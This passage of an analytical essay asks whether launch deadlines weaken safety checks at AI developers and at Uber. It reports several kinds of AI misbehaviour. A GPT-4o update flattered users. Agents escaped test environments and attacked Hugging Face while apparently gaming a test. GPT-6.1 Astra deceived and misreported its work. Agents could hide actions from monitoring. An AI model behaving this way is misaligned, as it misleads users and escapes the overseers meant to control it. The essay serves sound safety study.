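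In April, the team's representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This removes some of the pressure of a launch date, because a failed test no longer means a missed launch. In the invented example from the stopping rule, if having an older version to sell cut the cost of a week's delay from $5 million to $1 million, the best test length would rise from 3.6 weeks to 6.8.

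But OpenAI's plan, as the representative described it, covered only the case in which evaluators found something alarming, not the case in which they ran out of time to look. A stronger rule would require OpenAI to launch the older version whenever tests on the new one were unfinished.

The party shows that managers and testers expected the model to pass. It's harder to report bad news to people who have already planned a celebration, but the party doesn't show that managers would have ignored a failure.

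Neither the staff nor OpenAI pointed to a defect that the short test had missed, so the third and fourth links are absent. That gives little reassurance about the test, because the evaluators were looking for rare and extreme dangers, and a model could have one for a long time before anybody misused it.

GPT-4o may not have been an exception. The Sun Journal also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done so that a new product could ship on time. He resigned in February 2024, three months before the GPT-4o launch, so he must have seen the pattern in earlier work. His remark supports the first two links in general but doesn't identify a defect either.

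### The update that flattered its users

A year later, OpenAI shipped an update that introduced a serious defect in GPT-4o, which the tests of May 2024 therefore couldn't have caught. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement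 on its own.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before its launch, said its behavior felt slightly off. None explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it, although OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance. The company decided to trust the trial, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

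OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in either of its two accounts of the GPT-4o update. It hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so waiting another week wouldn't have broken a public promise. It may have had an internal schedule, since it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, and a company has little reason to volunteer that it was in a hurry. But the decision to release the update makes sense without a deadline, because OpenAI followed the thumbs-up ratings, which it could count, over a tester's unease, which it couldn't.

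OpenAI neglected one kind of quality because it was measuring another, which is another form of the multitask problem. In Willison's view (2025), given on his blog, the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the hands-on testers. A company with no launch dates could make the same mistake.

More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it differently. The trial measured whether users liked the update, and they did. Running it for a month, or with ten times as many users, might have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer trial could have detected such changes only if someone had been looking for them, whereas a test written for sycophancy might have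 caught the fault in an afternoon.

It's also hard to say that OpenAI waived a release gate, because the testers' impressions weren't one. OpenAI used even its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. Afterwards it promised to treat such faults as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

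The episode gives mixed support for fixing faults after release. OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday, recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about a day. That is quick for a product with so many users. But the rollback didn't undo any impulsive decisions that users had made in those few days, encouraged by the new model's responses.

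### Warnings about monitoring in 2026

The third case explicitly links a deadline to a safeguard. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered two employees' warnings about monitoring by saying that the models had to come out on time. According to the New York Times story in DT Next, the warnings came months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the company added no security protocols in response. The newspaper saw the employees' messages raising concerns, but it's unclear from the story whether the executives also answered in writing.

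Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said that the company had slowed some AI development. In his reported comments, he neither confirmed nor denied the remark about releasing on time.

Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released carried out the attack in July 2026. The order of events is suggestive, since the attack followed a warning about monitoring and a reply about the schedule, and better monitoring might have stopped it.

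To prove that the schedule caused the attack, an investigator would still have to show that the tests that worried the employees were the ones that went wrong, or at least had the same safeguards. The investigator would also have to show that the monitoring the employees wanted would have raised an alarm early enough for somebody to act, and that OpenAI refused it because of the date, not because of its cost or because managers thought the danger was remote.

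OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol as a preview on 26 June, before the attack, so it can't have been rushing the July test to meet the preview deadline. It could have been rushing to meet a date for the wider release or for the unreleased model. It may also have set up the test environment under an earlier deadline and never improved it.

There are other possible causes. METR concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. METR had already seen OpenAI's models game tests in similar ways, and a model can learn to do this in training no matter how much time evaluators have later. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". That comes closer to blaming competition, but it was an outsider's impression.

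Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other computers. These three companies and OpenAI may all have been in too much of a hurry, or such models may be difficult to contain even without time pressure. DT Next reports that OpenAI has had the most known incidents, about a dozen, but a company that looks harder for incidents will also find more.

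OpenAI may also have waived one of its own rules. Safety experts told Fortune that the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policies required it to pause their development temporarily. This was an allegation, since deciding whether a model has reached that level is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

The attack happened during a test, but the Times story also describes a defect in a released product. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, who works there, said the report languished until he contacted friends at OpenAI. The company then fixed the bug and paid the foundation $500. Nobody has reported that a launch date weakened the check that should have found it, so the story doesn't link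 the deadline it describes to a defect in a released product.

### Uber's test car

The Uber crash, unlike the OpenAI cases, led to an official investigation with access to the company's records. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a test vehicle with an operator on board, not a product on sale, but it was driving on a public road among people who hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

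According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and after each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

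The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking because false alarms were common. By then it could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of a collision. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash, but the operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

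Reporters found considerable schedule pressure in Uber's self-driving project before the crash. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the project and planned to take a test ride in April 2018. Staff wanted the ride to go well. The cars were struggling to meet a goal of 13 miles between operator interventions, yet their total mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million at the time of the crash. Autofile (2018) also relayed the newspaper's finding that Uber was under growing pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year.

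Around October 2017, Uber cut the number of people in most of its self-driving test cars from two to one. Employees told managers that someone working alone might find it harder to stay alert. Uber replied that it had made the change slowly and that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe.

Uber told investigators that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made it easy for one person to do both operators' jobs. Putting more cars on the road is an output target rather than a deadline. The NTSB accepted that the second operator's job had been to take notes, but concluded that removing that person also removed a safeguard. A second operator might have seen the danger, and their presence would at least have reminded the other to watch the road.

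The evidence conflicts on why Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own automated system was driving. Employees and internal documents suggested that Uber had turned off emergency braking features partly to impress Khosrowshahi on his ride, according to Business Insider. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Both accounts could be true, since a car that keeps braking for imaginary obstacles is unpleasant to ride in and hard to test.

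The board's statement of probable cause lists the operator's distraction first. It then lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentions Herzberg's decision to cross there, after taking drugs that may have affected her judgement, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It doesn't mention a deadline or the chief executive's ride.

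The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority" (Insurance Journal, 2019). That could describe a company in a hurry or one that didn't know how to manage safety. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without any experience in the field. The company filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. A later launch date might not have changed any of this.

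The evidence on the fourth link is better here than in any of the OpenAI cases, because engineers reran the crash in simulation. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the collision with its software from September 2018, six months after the crash, and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and missed her. By December, Uber had also solved the radar conflict by changing the frequency of its own radars.

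These results show that Uber could have fixed the faults within months, but not that it would have done so without the crash, which showed its engineers what to fix. They had reason to know earlier, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators often met jaywalkers and were trained to deal with them. More months of the same road tests would also have exposed more people to the cars. Uber needed a stricter check before it put the cars on the road.

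### Judging the witnesses

Much of the evidence in these cases comes from people who chose to speak, and they may not be typical. Suppose 500 people at a company know about a launch and, even if it was well run, each has a 0.5% chance of both believing it was rushed and telling a reporter. At least three would then do so in about 46% of well-run launches. The GPT-4o story's three unhappy sources are therefore weak evidence on their own. The story is convincing mainly because OpenAI's representative, who was defending the tests, agreed that the timing had been squeezed.

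The opposite bias also exists, since employees who fear for their careers may say nothing about a rushed launch. Silence about a launch is therefore not evidence that it went well. The Post's sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, and in June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements.

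The three people in the GPT-4o story are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they ran the tests or heard about them from colleagues, or whether they had fallen out with their managers. The representative who defended OpenAI was also anonymous, which makes the company's defense harder to check too. The messages that the Times saw make it unlikely that the employees invented their warnings later. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the story.

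Hindsight affects even documents written before the event, because people in a large company send many warnings and reporters look for the ones that came before a disaster. To judge what a warning was worth, a reader would need to know how many similar warnings came before tests in which nothing went wrong.

*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email in which a manager, Robbie Miller, warned Uber's leaders about frequent accidents. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the fatal crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. Miller may still have been right to worry, since a car that brakes unpredictably is more likely to be hit from behind. But no one would have expected the fatal crash from these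 numbers alone.

Official investigators have the same problem with hindsight, because they begin with an accident and look for weaknesses that might explain it. Probably no one would have investigated a company with an equally poor safety culture but no accident. Khosrowshahi told employees "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, but readers can't tell from an admission like that which decision was to blame.

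### Robinson's 12 launches

David Robinson's account avoids some of these weaknesses. He explained his resignation from OpenAI under his own name in an October 2026 Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and, as The Indian Express reports, helped draft the Preparedness Framework, so he knew both the rules and how the company applied them. Someone who resigns in protest has a reason to make the problem sound serious, but Robinson is also saying that rules he helped write were not enough, which is uncomfortable to admit.

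Robinson thinks the problem goes deeper than particular rules or laws. People Matters quotes him as saying that AI companies should "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't lead to disaster. Redundancy helps because three independent safeguards that each miss one danger in ten will together miss only one in a thousand. If a company removes two of them to save time, it will miss one in ten. Uber did something like this when it switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, delayed braking by its own system and removed the second operator, each for a reason that seemed good at the time.

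In the passages the two outlets quote, Robinson doesn't name a launch where shortened testing let a defect through. His main example, an incident in which a "swarm" of OpenAI agents acted without human oversight, wasn't a product release. His testimony is good evidence that an experienced insider thought the company was moving too fast, but only indirect evidence about the reliability of what it released.

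He followed 12 launches from the inside, so unlike the other witnesses, he may know how often evaluators had to drop a planned test and how often the test plan stayed intact. Even a rough count would show whether GPT-4o's compressed week of testing was normal.

### What 272 experts expect

Surveys reach people other than those who came forward with complaints. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 kinds of risk. One of these risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

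Experts rated competitive dynamics 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity over the next five years, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They gave it a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They lowered that estimate to 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, one of the largest drops for any risk. So the experts seem to think the pressure to race can be reduced.

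These numbers are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they aren't calibrated frequencies. The category also covers races between states, so an expert could give it a high score while thinking that ordinary launch dates do little harm. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own field, so the 16.6% comes from fewer than 272 people. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five chosen most often.

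The survey has an advantage over the testimony because the experts answered before the events of 2026, so the attack on Hugging Face can't have influenced their views. But they had presumably read the same stories about GPT-4o and o3 as everyone else, and some of them had helped develop the theory. The Anh Han, who co-wrote the race models with 100 simulated developers, is one of the paper's authors, many of whom also served on the panel. Agreement between the theory and the survey is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

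### Why so much of the evidence is about OpenAI

Three of the four cases, Robinson's essay and the reports of o3's short test window all concern OpenAI. This may be because OpenAI hurries more than its rivals, or because it attracts more reporters, has more former employees willing to talk and publishes more about its own mistakes. The sycophancy case is well documented because OpenAI wrote two accounts of it within about a week of the release, and a company that quietly replaced a faulty update would have left no such record to analyse.

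Staff have left other companies with similar complaints. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't say which actions he meant, so his letter can't be tied to a particular release. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, told the Times that other AI companies were not much better. These cases show that launch dates can limit safety work at one leading developer, but not how it compares with the others.

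### The links in each case

The table separates what a company conceded or an official body found from what only reporters' sources have alleged.

| Case | 1. A target existed | 2. It changed a check | 3. A defect shipped | 4. More time would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Yes: a launch date in May | Partly conceded: OpenAI says the timing was "squeezed" but the tests were complete | None identified | No evidence |
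| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No deadline documented | OpenAI admits that it put user trials ahead of its testers' doubts, but not because of a date | Yes: OpenAI withdrew the update | Doubtful: it needed a different test |
| OpenAI's test monitoring, 2026 | Alleged: executives wanted models out on time | Alleged: OpenAI added no safeguards after the warnings | No: the attack happened during testing | Unproven |
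| Uber crash, March 2018 | Yes for a larger test fleet; the April ride and the launch goal come from press reports | Yes: Uber removed the second operator to run more cars | Yes on a public road, but in a test car | Partly: later software avoids the crash in a simulation, but engineers wrote it afterwards |

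## Releases that were delayed or cancelled, and company rules about rivals

Launch dates do not always override failed checks. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed a check, and had already slowed work on the previous Astra model in August. Anthropic also held models back that autumn.

### The August pause

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it also slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, because early tests suggested the model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model can meet this threshold by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model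 citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. The planned launch date was unclear.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Engineers used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and extend monitoring. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total.

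The large training run restarted on 28 August. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its new safeguards were strong enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

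Astra came out 69 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the series average of 65, so nobody could have inferred the pause from the release dates. OpenAI may have given up an unusually early launch, or it may have done the safety work in time it needed anyway.

The tests that cleared Astra were also less conclusive than they looked. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But when Britain's AISI ran simulations before Astra's public release, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

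AISI ran its test without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have realised that the targets weren't real. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had AISI's figures when it approved the launch. Even so, a developer can honestly pass a test it designed itself and still release a model that fails another organisation's test.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons publicly, although under the company's rules its leadership makes the final decision.

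The model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less easily on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This improvement and the failure may be connected, since an agent that keeps going past obstacles may also go past a prohibition.

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat faults in a model's behavior as reasons to stop a launch. The cancellation is the best public evidence that it kept this promise, and the clearest known case of an AI developer giving up a planned release month because a model failed a check.

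OpenAI has not said how much the cancellation cost, but the amount was probably modest. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it planned to keep refining the cancelled model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, between 59 and 88 days after GPT-6 Astra, which is well within the range of the earlier gaps between releases.

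InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of AI agents at less than a third of the cost. If OpenAI already expected such a model in September, it gave up little by skipping GPT-6.1. To judge whether the cancellation made the product safer, customers would need to compare the two models on the honesty and scope tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

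OpenAI was also in a second training pause when it cancelled the release. On 20 September, an agent built on a different model had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced several delays on 30 November, and some news reports treated them as one. Two of them concern models it had already trained. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened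 monitoring.

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when the extra work is finished. But the post also gives a reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, the company kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November,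 ten days before its shares began trading.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The typical leader on Epoch's index stayed on top for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of such a lead if it pushed the launch back by the same amount.

Although a delay can be expensive for the company that makes it, this one may do little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low.

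### Caution or an unfinished product

Companies also postpone products because they don't work. In June 2024, Apple announced a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would use personal information from a customer's phone and carry out tasks in apps. It advertised these features with its new iPhones, then postponed them in March 2025. According to Bloomberg, a senior Siri manager had told staff the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

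Apple had a strong incentive to ship, because it had already sold phones on the promise of the new features, and some customers sued. It waited anyway, but a launch on time might have hurt it more than the delay did, because every user would have noticed an assistant that failed one time in three. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were similar, because customers dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Race theory predicts that competition weakens checks least when they are for faults like these. GPT-6 Astra's delay is better evidence of concern for other people, since most victims of a cyberattack are not OpenAI's customers.

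A company can also describe a delay as a safety measure when the real cause is commercial, such as a shortage of computing power or a model that isn't good enough to sell. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders need at least the original release date and the result of the failed test to tell a safety delay from a commercial one.

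Announced delays are a biased sample because a developer can earn praise for holding a model back but has no reason to announce that it waived a check. Suppose a developer's models fail ten checks in a year, and it delays three releases and waives the other seven checks. If it announces only the delays, it will appear to delay a release every time a model fails a check.

### What made the dates give way

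| Work held back | Stated reason | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | Several weeks, from an unknown date | Release from 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's training in August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's training in September | An agent reached the internet | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
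| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and work beyond its authority | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| General release of new Anthropic models | Weak misuse classifiers | Until the classifiers improve | Still on hold on 30 November |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Start planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI's written threshold probably contributed to its decision to slow Astra in August. The company had committed to stronger safeguards for any model at the Critical level, and it acted when it only suspected that Astra had reached that level. But it cited both this suspicion and the Hugging Face attack, which had happened less than a month earlier. Companies may find it easier to follow a written rule just after a public failure.

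OpenAI's decision to pause training doesn't seem to have depended on its rivals. Only days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI's pause is hard to explain if companies slow down only when their competitors do. By the time it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, however, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both called for slower development, so OpenAI had more reason to expect restraint from its main rival.

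Employees may also have had some influence. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's balance of speed and thoroughness in 2025. If skilled people leave a company that hurries, competition for staff gives it a reason to slow down, even while competition for customers pushes it to release sooner.

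The law's influence is harder to trace. California sued OpenAI in November, after the company had made all of its decisions listed in the table, though OpenAI's lawyers could have expected a lawsuit before then. Anthropic's prospectus shows how legal duties can make a delay more credible, but it doesn't show that those duties caused the delay.

A simpler explanation for some of the delays is that the developers had little to lose. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 without losing much because it had another flagship to sell, and its fallback plan for GPT-4o in 2024 would have reduced its losses from a failed test. By Amodei's account, Anthropic gave up more when it held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That claim is the strongest evidence that a developer will accept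 a large competitive loss, but it comes from the developer itself.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and whether it would pause now depends partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, it loses its influence and lets them set the pace.

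The new rule formalises the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong's race model, which takes only as much care as its lead allows. Leads are so short that the condition may seldom apply. A company that is seven weeks ahead and needs three months to repair a safeguard can't finish before a rival catches up.

Critics also object that a company may never have to keep a promise that depends on others. Anthropic made another pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches said "never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

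Anthropic's conduct in November was more cautious than this rule suggests, because it delayed training without waiting for anyone else. Amodei defends the broader strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts a good practice and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

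thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic draws others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. This is a bad bargain if even the best company's safety standard is far too low, as the blogger believes. Amodei's anecdote about recruits does show how good practices might spread. It can't show whether they spread faster than the pressure to hurry.

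In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so: it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

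The argument for this clause is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, they gain little when OpenAI relaxes the same protection. The argument doesn't work for accidents, because a competitor's badly controlled agent doesn't make OpenAI's agents safer. If each of two models independently has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is almost 10%. OpenAI could fix this problem by limiting the clause to misuse.

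The clause also affects what rivals expect. A developer that cuts its safeguards to get ahead normally hopes that careful competitors will stay slow. It has less to gain if it knows that OpenAI may respond by relaxing its own requirements. But if a rival releases a careless product anyway, both companies may end up with weaker safeguards. OpenAI limits the damage by promising to keep its standard higher than the rival's, but that standard could still be low if the rival's is very low.

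In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) coded 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. Several leading AI developers were missing because they weren't listed when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025. Anthropic's prospectus later warned investors about competition, but the concern was that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", not that competition could weaken safety.

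### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, are the remedy that has gone furthest in practice. Besides OpenAI's four assessors, Anthropic has taken in METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Johnson. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, to study how quickly AI is accelerating the company's research rather than to test one release. It had only one or two weeks for the OpenAI models of 2025.

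In a pilot review at OpenAI, this access let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, find a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups hadn't verified the fixes. AISI had the same problem with GPT-5.5.

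Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's summary. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may also soften their criticism so that they are invited back. Like OpenAI's own safety group, outside evaluators can't change a release date unless a contract or a law lets them.

### Safety cases and audits

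A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's proposal to require one during training would reverse the burden of proof, so training would have to wait if the safety case were not finished in time.

OpenAI came close to this procedure in August, when it kept its largest run on hold until it had met new safety and security requirements. But it wrote the requirements, collected the evidence and judged the result itself. On 20 September, about three weeks after the run restarted, an agent reached the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown ways to escape. So serious weaknesses had remained after OpenAI met the August requirements, though monitoring detected the September escape within 15 minutes.

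OpenAI's August rules expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a critical alert within 30 minutes, but Mint reports that the training run didn't stop until about two and a half hours after the warning. If the warning counted as critical, staff missed the target by about two hours, and a safety case that relied on a 30-minute response would have been wrong.

Lifland says risk assessment is still so immature that regulators will have to make contested judgments when they decide whether to block a model. But he thinks the government should have that power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

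Mandatory audits, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, have an outside party assess the developer. Amodei has called for government agencies, or organisations that they license, to test every frontier model, and for the government to be able to block a release or a training run. Even licensed auditors would have the same reason to be lenient as New York's vehicle inspection stations if developers chose and paid them. An agency could avoid this by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees itself.

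According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress would have let a judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Under that bill, an AI medical assistant that gave a few dozen patients the wrong dose could stay on sale. Amodei's November proposal is broader, but it is an outline, not a bill.

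### Slowing down together

Coordinated pacing tries to deal with rivalry directly by making every developer wait, so that none loses its place by testing longer. In the invented example, a binding rule that removed the threat of a rival releasing first would bring the best test length back to 3.6 weeks.

So far, companies have mostly made voluntary promises. Several signed an agreement with President Trump in September 2026 to police themselves, according to Scripps News. Anthropic has also begun experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

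The waiting period would do little to protect customers, because it restricts a developer's use of a model in research but not its sale. A company could wait 90 days to use a new model in research and still release it to the public on the first day, barely tested.

Amodei would also let the government block a model's training or release when its safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. He prefers this to limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because it rewards them for building safer technology, but Lifland prefers the limits. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than safety, but a limit gives developers no particular reason to test their products well. It may even lead managers to take computing power away from evaluators unless safety work is exempt.

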